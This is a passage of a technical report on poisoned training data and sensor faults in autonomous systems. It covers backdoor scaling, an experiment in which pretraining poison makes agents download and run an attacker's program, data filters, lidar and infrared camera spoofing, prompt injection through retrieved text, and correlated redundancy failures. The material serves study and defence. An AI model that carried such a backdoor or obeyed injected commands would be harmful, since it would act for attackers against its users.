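Smooth mathematical models of training generally give an exponent of exactly 2. Training leaves a model near the point of lowest error, and a small shift away from that point raises the error by about the square of the distance. The team measured exponents that were not whole numbers, so something in real training must break this pattern. They propose that the cause is data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples reduces the effect of the poisoned data but also discards some of that information, and the best compromise produces a fractional exponent.

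They solved a simplified version exactly, in which a number *q* describes how rare the extreme examples are. The exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) when data are scarce relative to what the model has to learn, and 2 − 2/*q* when data are plentiful. For *q* = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. With an exponent of 0.5, a hundredth of the poison still does a tenth of the damage, much more than the smooth models predict.

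The theory neither explains nor contradicts the 250-document result, because Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoors. It does give developers a reason to measure the share of bad data when they are worried about general quality, and the number of bad documents when they are worried about a backdoor. The power law is also consistent with the normal test scores. The 250 documents in the largest models were a share about 6,000 times smaller than 1%, so even with an exponent of 0.5 they would do about 80 times less general damage than 1% poison. This estimate extrapolates the law a long way, and Halder and colleagues warn that it may not hold for very small shares. Their link between the simplified version and real language models also rests on assumptions they have not yet established.

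### Tests of more harmful behaviour

A model that runs commands on a computer can do more damage than one that prints gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the data for the first stage of training, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

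With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. The trigger was text that could occur naturally in a user's request. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. On requests without a trigger, the models ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they scored about as well as clean models on ordinary benchmarks.

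These results are a reason to be cautious about the figure of 250. The 0.1% share corresponds to about 500,000 documents. When the team used only 2,500, with the rare string, the command appeared on 1.4% of requests. That was a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so chance affects the results at this level. Teaching a model a harmful action that survives further training may take many more poisoned documents than teaching it to produce gibberish. But Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their experiment cannot show whether the number needed grows with the dataset.

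The effect of model size is unsettled too. In Hu's experiment the backdoor worked more often as size increased, from 13.1% of requests in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when the aim was milder, a preference for one brand over another. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference and their two largest kept less than 15%. Perhaps a brand preference fades because later training includes similar questions, whereas a rare trigger never comes up again. Neither team tested a model above 4 billion parameters, so extending either trend to today's largest models would be a guess.

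### Reading a sample

A developer might hope to find poison by reading some of the data. At 1,000 tokens per document, the 260 billion tokens behind the largest of Souly's models make 260 million documents. If 250 of them are bad, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)^*n*

| Documents read | Chance of including a bad one | Reading time at one minute each |
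|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 170 hours |
| 100,000 | 9% | 1,700 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 62% | 17,000 hours |
| 3,100,000 | 95% | 52,000 hours |

The reading in the last row would take one person about 26 years of full-time work, assuming they recognise every bad document on sight. A reader who misses half of the bad documents would have to read twice as much. Finding one also leaves nearly all the others in place. To get from 250 bad documents down to 100, the number at which the attack failed in the experiment, readers would have to go through 60% of the dataset, or 156 million documents.

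Inspecting training data works much better on small datasets. If the shuttle operator has 20,000 street images and 250 are bad, a random sample of about 240 has a 95% chance of containing at least one bad image. The operator should still check as many images as it easily can, because a detector might learn a backdoor from fewer than 250 bad examples.

### Filters

Software can examine every document, and its usefulness depends on how much poisoned data it removes and how much good data it removes by mistake. The figures below allow only a rough comparison because they come from different kinds of data and different attacks.

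| Filter | Data | Bad data removed | Good data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual wording | Test-style questions | 2.8% | up to 5% |
| StarCoder2 quality filters | Program code | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| VDC | Images with text | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| TraceGuard | Images with text | 98.4% | 5.4% |

The filter for unusual wording removes text that a language model predicts poorly. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the poisoned questions were easier to predict than the clean ones, so the filter did worse than removing 5% of the data at random. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), three other detectors of abnormal text also failed, finding no poisoned examples in most configurations because those examples looked like ordinary questions and answers.

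The StarCoder2 filters, which prepare code for training, were not designed to catch poisoned code. Zhang and colleagues ran them on code from Poison Fountain and on ordinary code from GitHub. The filters accepted 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of the GitHub code. People who checked a sample of the Poison Fountain code found errors in 66.5% of it, so some of the accepted code was fine, but the filters clearly tested form rather than correctness.

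*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is the most promising of the four. It is based on the idea that an attacker can make each example look normal but has to repeat some pattern often enough to affect training. The filter therefore compares every image and its text with the rest of the collection. It looks, for instance, for a phrase that recurs beside very different pictures, or for a picture whose closest matches have unrelated text. It ranks the examples in several such ways and starts from those near the top of several rankings. The averages in the table cover 19 attack set-ups, and VDC was the best of the older filters in the same comparison.

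TraceGuard had some serious failures that the averages don't show. In a test of one attack with different shares of poisoned data, it missed the poison at all four shares below 5%. It also removed 5% to 10% of the examples in clean single-source collections and 20% of those in a clean mixed collection, so a developer cannot treat a removal as evidence of an attack. When the researchers adapted another attack to evade TraceGuard, it found only about 13% of the poison. Even when TraceGuard found 91% of the poison from one attack, removing only the detected examples in a follow-up test left the attack working 79% of the time. Removing all the poison reduced that to 1.55%.

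A text filter that matched TraceGuard's averages on the 260 million documents would remove 246 of the 250 bad ones, along with 14 million good ones. Expecting it to match those averages is optimistic, because the share of bad documents here is about 50,000 times smaller than 5%. The four bad documents left would probably be too few to plant the gibberish behaviour, so the filter would be worth the lost text. But anyone searching the removed documents for proof of an attack would find only one bad document in every 57,000.

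### Tracing sources and training again

Records of where each document came from allow a much narrower search. Zhang's team used such records to find their 564 documents. They collected 173 candidate addresses from online discussions, kept the eight that people had publicly described as serving generated content, and looked those up in Common Crawl's index. For three of the eight, the archived pages contained the tools' output. This took far less reading than a random sample would. However, it worked only because people had discussed the tools openly, and a careful attacker would not make an address public.

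Graf's team suggests giving less weight to pages where anyone can comment, and comparing successive copies of a page to see what outsiders have added. They have not measured how much poisoned text this would catch or how much good text it would lose. The record would also have to separate comments from the article above them, or a poisoned comment on a respected newspaper's website would be attributed to the newspaper.

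Dataset publishers can prevent some tampering. Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a hash for each listed image so that a user's software can reject any image that has changed since it was listed, and six of the ten collections adopted this. The check also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing, and it can't catch an image that was already bad when it was listed. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back until trusted volunteers have had time to correct it.

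If a source looks suspicious, the developer can drop it and train the model again. This is the most reliable remedy when the poison came only from that source, because the new model is never trained on it. In Hu's experiment, models trained on clean text never ran the attacker's command, even when the trigger was present. Retraining a small detector may take hours, but retraining a large language model means repeating one of the most expensive parts of development.

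Retraining has drawbacks even when it is inexpensive. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot confirm that the backdoor is gone, because the old and new models may get the same scores on ordinary tests. Dropping a source also removes its useful data. If the shuttle operator's only winter images came from the suspect supplier, the new detector could be worse at finding pedestrians in snow. If the downloaded detector already had the backdoor, retraining it on cleaner street images may not remove the backdoor, because the operator never had the data that caused it.

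## How each kind of operational data goes wrong

Even a detector trained on clean, well-labelled images will miss a pedestrian hidden by mud on the lens. The errors that can occur in operational data depend on the modality, because each kind of sensor measures something different. A camera records only light and colour, so a life-size photograph of a person on the back of a van may look like a real person in its images. A lidar would measure a flat surface there. But a mirror can cause errors in lidar data, because the laser pulse bounces off it and comes back from an object somewhere else.

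*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the faults of cameras, lidar and radar and sorts them into five categories by cause.

| Category | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dead pixels | Ageing laser | Weakened amplifier |
| Environmental | Glare | Fog | Reflections that create ghost objects |
| Calibration | Uncorrected lens distortion | Shifted mounting | Antenna pointing slightly off |
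| Software | Half of a frame missing | Lost data packets | Outdated list of objects |
| Synergistic (two causes at once) | Cracked lens with condensation | Worn scanner in fog | Heat-bent housing with reflections |

The team derived the synergistic faults by combining entries from the other categories, so they are plausible combinations, not a record of observed failures.

Two safety standards cover the other four categories between them. ISO 26262 covers equipment that malfunctions, which includes most hardware, calibration and software faults. ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as designed but is inadequate for the conditions, such as a lidar in fog. A self-test of the lidar's electronics would find no fault.

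### Cameras

A camera measures how much light of each colour reaches each pixel, so software has to estimate distance from perspective, apparent size or a second camera. Low sun can wash out part of the picture, fog lowers the contrast, and a raindrop or smear of mud blurs or covers a patch. The chip that turns raw readings into a colour picture can also get the colours wrong.

The model receives all of this as ordinary pixels. If mud on the lens hides a pedestrian, the detector draws no box, just as it would on an empty road. Dirt can also add objects. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2026) describes an insect on the lens of a rear camera. The software that assembled the all-round view turned it into a giant fly that seemed to block the surroundings.

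A dirty camera still delivers frames on time and may report no fault, so other software has to detect that the picture has become useless. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is concerned that Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system, fails to detect this and warn the driver when visibility is poor. The agency's file lists nine crashes, one fatal. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to cover about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Tesla North's *NHTSA Probes Tesla FSD Performance in Glare and Low Visibility* (2026). The upgrade is a required step before a recall, but it does not establish a defect. NHTSA has asked Tesla for information on its testing and on how software updates have changed the detection of glare, fog and dust.

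### Lidar

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. If the echo takes *t* seconds, the distance is

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light. A pedestrian 40 metres away returns an echo after about 267 billionths of a second, and a timing error of one billionth moves the point by 15 cm. Many thousands of such points make up a point cloud, in which the model looks for clusters shaped like people or vehicles.

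Fog harms the point cloud in two ways. Droplets close to the sensor reflect some of the light and create false points, and the fog weakens the pulse on the way out and again on the way back. Possenti's team models the weakening by multiplying the echo's strength by

exp(−2*σr*)

where *r* is the distance and *σ* describes how thick the fog is. When people can see about 100 metres, *σ* is roughly 0.039 per metre. A pedestrian at 20 metres then returns 21% of the usual signal, and one at 40 metres only 4%. This is a simple model and real lidars differ, but it shows why distant objects disappear first.

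Dirt on a lidar's window leaves a blind patch, wet asphalt can absorb so much light that the road surface goes missing from the data, and pulses from another vehicle's lidar can add false points. Missing points are more dangerous than false ones. A beam that hits nothing also returns no echo, so the model cannot distinguish a weak laser from an open road. The lidar's range shrinks as its laser ages, but an operator may not notice because it still scans at its normal speed and shows everything nearby.

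### Radar

A radar does much the same with radio waves, and it also measures how fast an object is approaching from the change in the wave's frequency. Darkness does not affect it, and fog affects it much less than it affects the other two sensors. Its characteristic error is the ghost, a false object that has a distance and a speed like any real one. A ghost can appear when a wave bounces off a wall on its way back, because the wave then travels further than a direct echo and arrives from another direction. Other radars can also create false objects, and water or dirt on the radar's cover weakens real echoes.

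Radars also lose performance gradually. If a fraction *f* of the antenna elements fails, the toolkit that Possenti's team built reduces the signal by −20 log₁₀(1 − *f*) decibels. With a quarter of the elements gone, the echo has 56% of its former power. Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, so the radar loses only about 13% of its range, which is easy to overlook on an ordinary drive.

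Misalignment affects all three sensors. If a knock turns a sensor by one degree, a pedestrian 40 metres away appears 70 cm to the side, possibly on the pavement instead of in the road. Possenti and colleagues point out that each sensor can still appear healthy in this state.

### Late and frozen data

A frozen camera frame can be a sharp picture of a road that was empty a moment ago. Nothing in the image lowers the model's confidence score, so the fault can be detected only by comparing the frame with the clock or with earlier frames.

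The toolkit can delay data by one, two, four or eight frames. For a camera or lidar that records ten frames a second, the longest delay is 0.8 seconds, in which a shuttle at 25 mph travels about nine metres. The radar in the team's recordings produces only four frames a second, so an eight-frame delay lasts two seconds, in which the shuttle travels about 22 metres. A delay of a few frames can therefore exceed the shuttle's braking margin.

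### Injecting the faults

The toolkit is free and adds faults to recorded data. It has 94 routines, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. A tester picks a fault, a stretch of consecutive frames and, for most faults, one of four severity levels. The software alters those frames and logs the fault, the affected part, the severity and the random seed for each frame, so that others can repeat the run exactly. A fault can stay the same throughout the stretch, as with a cracked lens, or get steadily worse, as with an ageing laser.

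The shuttle's engineers could run their detector on a clean recording and on the altered one, then count how many more pedestrians it missed in the altered one. They could also use the log to measure how long a fault monitor took to raise an alarm.

Possenti and colleagues have not yet measured any such effects. They show examples on one frame per sensor from Boreas, a public driving dataset, and have not calibrated the severity levels against damaged sensors or real bad weather. The "severe" level therefore reflects the team's judgment, and a detector that passes it may not have been tested in conditions anything like a snowstorm. The radar routines also require a full radar image, while many car radars output only a list of objects.

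Nascimento and colleagues measured the effects of errors later in the chain, in the information that perception software passes to driving software. They ran 18,356 simulations of automated vehicles crossing a junction without traffic lights, and altered this information in 9,661 of them. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and errors in direction each significantly raised the odds of a collision. An error they call linear drift brought vehicles closer together without a significant rise in collisions.

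These errors match the faults above fairly well, since mud produces a blind region, a radar ghost is a phantom object, and a knocked sensor measures directions incorrectly. The simulations covered only one type of junction, so the results might differ for a shuttle pulling up at a crowded stop.

### Spoofing a lidar

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, reports the most realistic published test of lidar spoofing. They aimed lasers from the side of a private road at the lidar on an approaching car, which drove at up to 60 km/h and was as far as 110 metres away. The laser light drowned out the echoes from a pedestrian standing near the lane. Earlier physical experiments had reached at most 15 metres, with cars that stood still or moved at walking pace.

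At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detector at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. Without the attack, the detector always found the pedestrian at 20 to 30 metres. Braking from that speed takes 20 metres, plus the distance travelled while reacting, so a car that first detected the pedestrian at 20 metres would probably not stop in time.

Some newer lidars send pulses in pairs with a varying gap and accept only echoes with the matching gap, a feature called pulse fingerprinting. Sato's team adapted the attack to one of these lidars and reported 100% success beyond 40 metres at 60 km/h. Success fell to 50% at 20 to 30 metres. The 50% figure is hard to interpret because the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that distance even without an attack.

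The team also attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system, and the vehicle crashed into a mock-up of a parked car. A real attacker would face more difficulties than the researchers, who had a straight, flat road to themselves and knew the height of the lidar. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, lists viewing angle, distance and newer hardware defences among the limits on lidar spoofing. The 2025 road test shows that distance is a weaker limit than the older experiments suggested.

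Attackers can also add objects. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes outdoor trials in which six mirrors produced a dense cluster of points, roughly the shape and size of a vehicle, as a car approached from 20 metres at 8 km/h. Other attacks target a vehicle's estimate of its own position, which may depend on lidar where satellite positioning is unreliable. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) reports nearly 100% success in a real-world trial against three programs that make such estimates, though with an older model of lidar.

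### Spoofing a camera

Many camera chips respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) placed a spinning infrared display in front of traffic signs and filmed the signs from 5 to 20 metres away. They measured the share of video frames in which an image classifier misread the sign.

One classifier misread a stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance. A second misread it in 41% to 100% of frames, depending on the distance and the pattern. A 30 km/h sign was harder to disguise up close, with 2% to 17% of frames misread at 5 metres and 41% to 100% at 10 metres or more. The most common wrong answer was "no vehicles". With the lights off and the display still spinning, both classifiers read every frame correctly, so the infrared light caused the errors.

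The attack needs dim light, because the camera's exposure has to last for a full turn of the display. It also needs a camera without an infrared filter. Fitting a filter is the obvious defence, but manufacturers sometimes want infrared sensitivity for better images at night.

Kühr and colleagues tested classifiers rather than a commercial vehicle, and results could differ greatly between the two. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attacker has to succeed whenever the system could detect it, so an attack that causes misreadings in 78% of frames might still fail. The system could also keep a wrong reading in memory.

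### Text and records

Physics limits the readings a sensor can plausibly produce, but people can write anything in a maintenance note, and a false note can look exactly like a true one. Software can reject some wrong numbers in records, such as a patient weight of 700 kg. But if a nurse enters 154 pounds in a field meant for kilograms, the record shows a heavy but possible patient, and any dose calculated from that weight is 2.2 times what it should be. An entry such as "no known allergies" has no range to check.

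Many systems built on language models retrieve documents while in use and give them to the model in the same text as the user's request. Developers train these models to follow instructions, so a model may carry out a command it finds in a retrieved page. Labeling the page as reference material does not reliably prevent this. The command can change what the system is trying to do, which makes it different from a false lidar point that only puts an obstacle in the wrong place. Security researchers call this problem prompt injection.

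Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned agent ran the attacker's command at least once on about a tenth of test requests when the text it read contained a rare string. That agent had a backdoor, but a clean model can also follow a plainly worded command in text it reads, in which case the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the training data.

Since the content proves so little, the operator has to rely more on where the text came from. A website's name doesn't reliably show who wrote the text, because readers' comments often remain when software converts a page to plain text, as they did in Graf and colleagues' tests. A shuttle mechanic's AI assistant could receive a stranger's comment from the brake manufacturer's website as though the manufacturer had written it.

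The operator can limit retrieval to a fixed set of documents that only known people can edit. The operator can also prevent the assistant from taking risky actions, such as clearing a fault code, after it has read anything outside that set. Neither measure catches an honest mistake in the official manual.

### Checks on a single stream

Range and rate limits are the simplest checks on sensor data. Software rejects values that the sensor could not have measured and changes that are too fast to be real. At ten frames a second, a person running at 5 metres a second moves half a metre between frames, so a jump of four metres is an error. These checks catch corrupted numbers and false objects that flicker in and out. They miss slow drift, and they miss a pedestrian whom a spoofer has hidden from the start, because the software has no earlier position to compare. Tight limits can also reject a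 real detection, such as a child who suddenly runs out from behind a parked van.

Timing checks compare timestamps and frame numbers to find late, lost or misordered data. Possenti and colleagues recommend them for detecting software faults. A tester should also compare the frames themselves, because two real camera images almost always differ slightly, so an exact repeat suggests a frozen feed even if the timestamp is new. Neither comparison catches a constant delay if the sensor stamps each frame after the delay. Mud and fog also go undetected, because the affected frames still arrive on time.

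Software can check a sensor's calibration against an object in a known position, such as the edge of the vehicle's own bonnet or a target on the depot wall. It can also check a lidar against a flat road, which the lidar should measure as level. The road check reveals a sensor that has tipped forwards or sideways, but not one that has turned left or right, because a flat road is level in every direction. Because slow drift can stay below the alarm threshold for months, Possenti and colleagues recommend comparing sensors with one another, which a system with a single data stream cannot do.

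Blockage detection software checks for parts of the picture that stay the same while the vehicle moves, for a loss of sharpness, or for lidar beams that return nothing. It works well for a leaf or a lump of mud, but a thin, even film of dirt is harder to detect because no part of the picture stands out. Lidar beams aimed at open sky return nothing on a clear day, so the software also has to work out which beams should have hit something. The alarm also has to lead to action, and the Tesla investigation covers the driver warning as well as the detection.

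The most demanding checks compare the data with what physics allows. A solid object blocks laser light, so a lidar should measure nothing directly behind it, and a cluster of points without such a shadow is suspect. This check can expose some injected objects, but it is less useful after an attack that floods the receiver. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the affected part of the point cloud becomes nearly random, and the false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones based on the point cloud alone. Software might still detect that something is wrong, but it could not recover a pedestrian in that area.

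A lidar can do better by checking each echo before it turns the echo into a point. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, built a prototype chip for lidars that send pulses in pairs and randomly vary both the gap and the relative strength of the two pulses. The lidar accepts a returning pair only if

|Δ*t* measured − Δ*t* sent| ≤ *τ* and |*r* measured − *r* sent| ≤ *ε*

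where Δ*t* is the gap, *r* is the ratio of the two strengths, and *τ* and *ε* are small tolerances. Both pulses travel the same path and hit the same object, which weakens them equally, so the ratio survives the journey. An attacker who floods the receiver may match the gap by luck but is much less likely to match both.

In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, spoofing ruined every measurement without the check, and 73% survived with it. That may well be enough, because Sato's team found that an attack apparently had to remove at least 95% of a pedestrian's points to fool their detector completely. The result is still preliminary because Nonaka and colleagues applied the check to recorded data and did not test it against the adapted attack that had beaten pulse fingerprinting.

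The chip would probably not stop the mirrors either. A mirror sends back the lidar's own pulses, with the right gap and the right ratio. The lidar correctly measures how far the light travelled, but it computes positions as if the light had travelled in a straight line.

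## When redundant sensors fail together

Darkness can hide a pedestrian from a camera but does not affect a radar, so the shuttle's engineers might fit both and expect each to detect pedestrians the other misses. How much safer this makes the shuttle depends on how often both sensors miss the same pedestrian. Engineers rarely know this rate, and even a small error in it can make the system look hundreds of times safer than it is.

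### What extra channels gain

Suppose a vehicle has three channels, each of which misses a pedestrian with probability *p*, and it brakes if at least two of them detect someone. This majority vote fails when two or three channels miss. If the failures are independent, a miss by one channel makes a miss by another no more likely. The chance that exactly two miss is then 3*p*²(1 − *p*), because there are three possible pairs, and the chance that all three miss is *p*³. Together they give

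3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

With *p* = 0.001, a single channel misses 1,000 pedestrians in a million and the vote misses about 3, so the two extra channels reduce misses about 330-fold.

Reliability engineers have a simple correction for common-cause failures, the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share *β* of each channel's failures comes from something that disables every channel at once, and that the rest are independent. The vote then fails with a probability of about

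*βp* + 3((1 − *β*)*p*)² − 2((1 − *β*)*p*)³

If *β* is 5%, the common cause alone accounts for 50 misses in a million, and the independent failures add fewer than 3.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Pedestrians missed per million | Gain over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 330-fold |
| 1% | 13 | 77-fold |
| 5% | 53 | 19-fold |
| 10% | 102 | 10-fold |

Adding more channels cannot raise the gain above 1/*β*. If *β* is 5%, going from three channels to five would raise the gain only from 19-fold to 20-fold, so the money would be better spent on finding and removing the common cause.

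The beta-factor model is crude, because a real common cause may disable two channels and leave the third working. With only two channels, engineers can describe the dependence with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the channels always fail together. If the vehicle brakes when either channel detects a pedestrian, it fails only when both miss, and the probability of that is

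*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.001, independent channels both miss one pedestrian in a million. A correlation of 0.1, which would count as weak in many fields, raises this to 101 in a million. Once the camera has missed someone, the chance that the radar has missed them too is *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*), or about 10%, compared with 0.1% if the channels were independent.

### Two frozen sensors and a working one

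On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea off the south coast of France, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany was about to return the leased aircraft to Air New Zealand, and the flight, 888T, was a check of its systems, according to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by BEA, the French accident investigation bureau.

The A320 has three sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The flight computers normally prevent this by limiting the angle, and the crew wanted to see this protection work.

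*Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reproduces the findings of BEA's final report. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water got into sensors 1 and 2, froze during the cruise, and blocked them at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which were normal angles for that part of the flight. The monitoring system gave the crew no warning.

The crew then slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet and waited for the protection to activate. Airbus's manual specifies 14,000 feet for such checks. The protection never activated, because the two frozen readings stayed low while the real angle rose. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots. The captain responded, but the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up, and the crew lost control as engine power increased. The recordings ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

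BEA inferred from the timing of the stall warning that sensor 3 was still working, so one correct reading was available, but the protection did not act on it. The best explanation comes from a later incident with an A321, a longer version of the same aircraft. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, the A321's computers compare each of the three readings with their average and reject any that differs by more than a set amount. They calculate with only units 1 and 2 unless they have rejected either one.

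If two of three sensors freeze at the same value, the correct sensor always reaches this rule's limit first as the readings diverge. Suppose the frozen sensors read *a* and the correct one reads *b*. The average is (2*a* + *b*)/3, so each frozen reading differs from it by a third of the gap between *a* and *b*, while the correct reading differs by two thirds. If the A320's computers followed the same rule in 2008, sensor 3 could not have restored the protection, whether or not the computers had formally rejected it.

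In the A321 incident on 5 November 2014, the computers rejected the correct sensor. Sensors 1 and 2 froze about eight minutes after the aircraft left Bilbao with 109 people on board. Their false readings triggered the stall protection unnecessarily. It pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. The computers rejected sensor 3, the correct one, about a minute after the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot.

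The fault message then listed sensor 3. Technicians on the ground suggested turning off unit 3 if necessary, and the crew tried this without effect. The technicians later worked out from the readings that the other two sensors had probably frozen. The crew turned off unit 2, which disabled the protection, and the aircraft landed safely. The manufacturer examined all three sensors and found no dirt, damage or defect that would explain the blockage.

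Regulators responded by requiring changes to both sensors and software. An American rule, prompted by reports of multiple blocked sensors, requires new software for these computers across the A320 family (Federal Register, 2019). In *Measuring the Angle of Attack*, Raab and Fezans (2024) warn that sensors of this kind are prone to common-cause failures, and that comparing duplicate sensors does not adequately detect them.

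Comparing redundant sensors with a different kind of measurement can work better than comparing them with each other. On Flight 888T, one computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The results disagreed, and a cockpit display showed a message to check the weight, but the crew did not notice it. A shuttle could make a similar check by comparing the speed measured at its wheels with the speed at which buildings pass through the lidar data.

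The Boeing 737 MAX carried two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS, its automatic system for lowering the nose, acted on only one at a time. False high readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and keeps MCAS from acting if they disagree. This comparison works well when one sensor is bad, but it would not detect the fault if both sensors froze at nearly the same angle.

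### One source behind several sensors

Satellite positioning receivers that seem independent can fail from a common cause. Two receivers from different manufacturers would protect the shuttle against a fault in either one, but both rely on the same faint signals from space. One nearby jammer can block both, and a spoofer can make both report the same false position, which would then look more trustworthy because the two readings match.

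This kind of interference has become common in aviation. In June 2025 the International Air Transport Association and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency reported that GPS signal losses had risen by 220% between 2021 and 2024. The figure does not measure how often aircraft received false signals.

An inertial unit can serve as a backup because it tracks movement with accelerometers and gyroscopes and needs no outside signal. Its estimates drift, so navigation software often corrects them with satellite positions. If the satellite position is false, the correction can carry the error into the backup. A shuttle may also use its position to look up crossings on a stored map, and use satellite time to match camera frames with lidar scans. One false signal could then affect several functions that have separate hardware.

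A tester can look for shared causes of failure by listing everything each sensor channel needs to work, including its power supply, clock, map, mounting, software libraries and cleaning routine. Any item listed under two channels could cause both to fail. The tester can then use fault injection to measure the effect, for example by shifting the shared clock by half a second and counting how many pedestrians each channel still finds. The list should include the trained models, because two detectors adapted from the same downloaded model may share its mistakes.

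### The case for testing subsystems separately

Engineers hope that channels fail independently, because that would make very safe systems practical to test. The best-known version of this argument comes from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of camera-based driving systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua wanted dangerous sensing mistakes to happen less than once in a billion hours of driving. Testing the whole system directly would take more than a billion hours, which is as much as 3.3 million cars drive in a year.

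They proposed three subsystems based on different technologies, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. They did not require perfect independence. Their assumption is that for any two subsystems

P(both fail) ≤ *c* × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

where *c* is a constant and full independence corresponds to *c* = 1. There are three pairs, so the vote misses a real danger with a probability of at most 3*cp*². The same limit applies to ghosts, which could make a car brake hard for no reason, and the total is at most 6*cp*². If each subsystem makes each kind of mistake once in 100,000 hours and *c* is 1, the limit is 0.6 mistakes in a billion hours. The developer could then test each subsystem for something like 100,000 hours.

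The algebra is correct, but *c* hides a very strong requirement. For two subsystems with the same failure rate, the formula for correlation gives

*c* = 1 + *ρ*(1 − *p*)/*p*

Because *p* is so small, even a slight correlation makes *c* very large. With *p* at one in 100,000 and a correlation of 0.01, *c* is about 1,000 and the limit rises to about 600 mistakes in a billion hours. The original target is guaranteed only if the correlation stays below about 0.000007.

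Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons to expect sensor errors to be nearly independent. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but are unlikely to confuse cameras. They accept that fog affects both cameras and lidar, but argue that it would cause different errors, with cameras missing objects and lidar reporting false ones.

The argument about radar is more convincing than the one about lidar. Fog creates false lidar points, but it also weakens real echoes, so a lidar could miss the same distant pedestrian as a camera. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that false obstacles in fog would make the car drive slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm. Slower driving would also reduce the danger to a pedestrian whom both sensors missed, but it would not make the misses independent.

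*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020) makes a similar case for Intel, with one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. If each fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, Weast calculates that both fail together once in 100 million hours, which is ten times better than the stated goal of once in 10 million hours. With a correlation of 0.01 between the failures, both would fail together about once in a million hours and miss the goal by a factor of ten.

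Weast's grouping does have the advantage of not relying on radar and lidar failing independently. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that the software for both sensors sometimes struggles to separate stationary objects from the background. Both sensors are therefore more likely to miss a stopped car at the same time. In a three-way vote, those two misses would outvote a camera that had detected the car.

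### How often neural networks make the same mistakes

Separate sensors still need software to interpret their data, and that software can itself make their failures correlated. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, measured how often neural networks fail on the same images. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or to sort tiny photographs into ten categories. They varied whether the two networks in a pair had the same training data, design and method of setting their starting values.

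For the letters, the correlation between errors was 0.71 when the training data, design and starting values were all the same, and 0.58 when all three differed. For the photographs, it fell from 0.73 to 0.65. Almost all of the reduction came from using separate training data. A developer who buys two differently designed detectors trained on the same street images may therefore gain less protection than expected.

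The shortfall was much larger with five networks. Each recognised about 91% of the letters. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about six letters in a million, but all five were wrong on about 4% of the letters.

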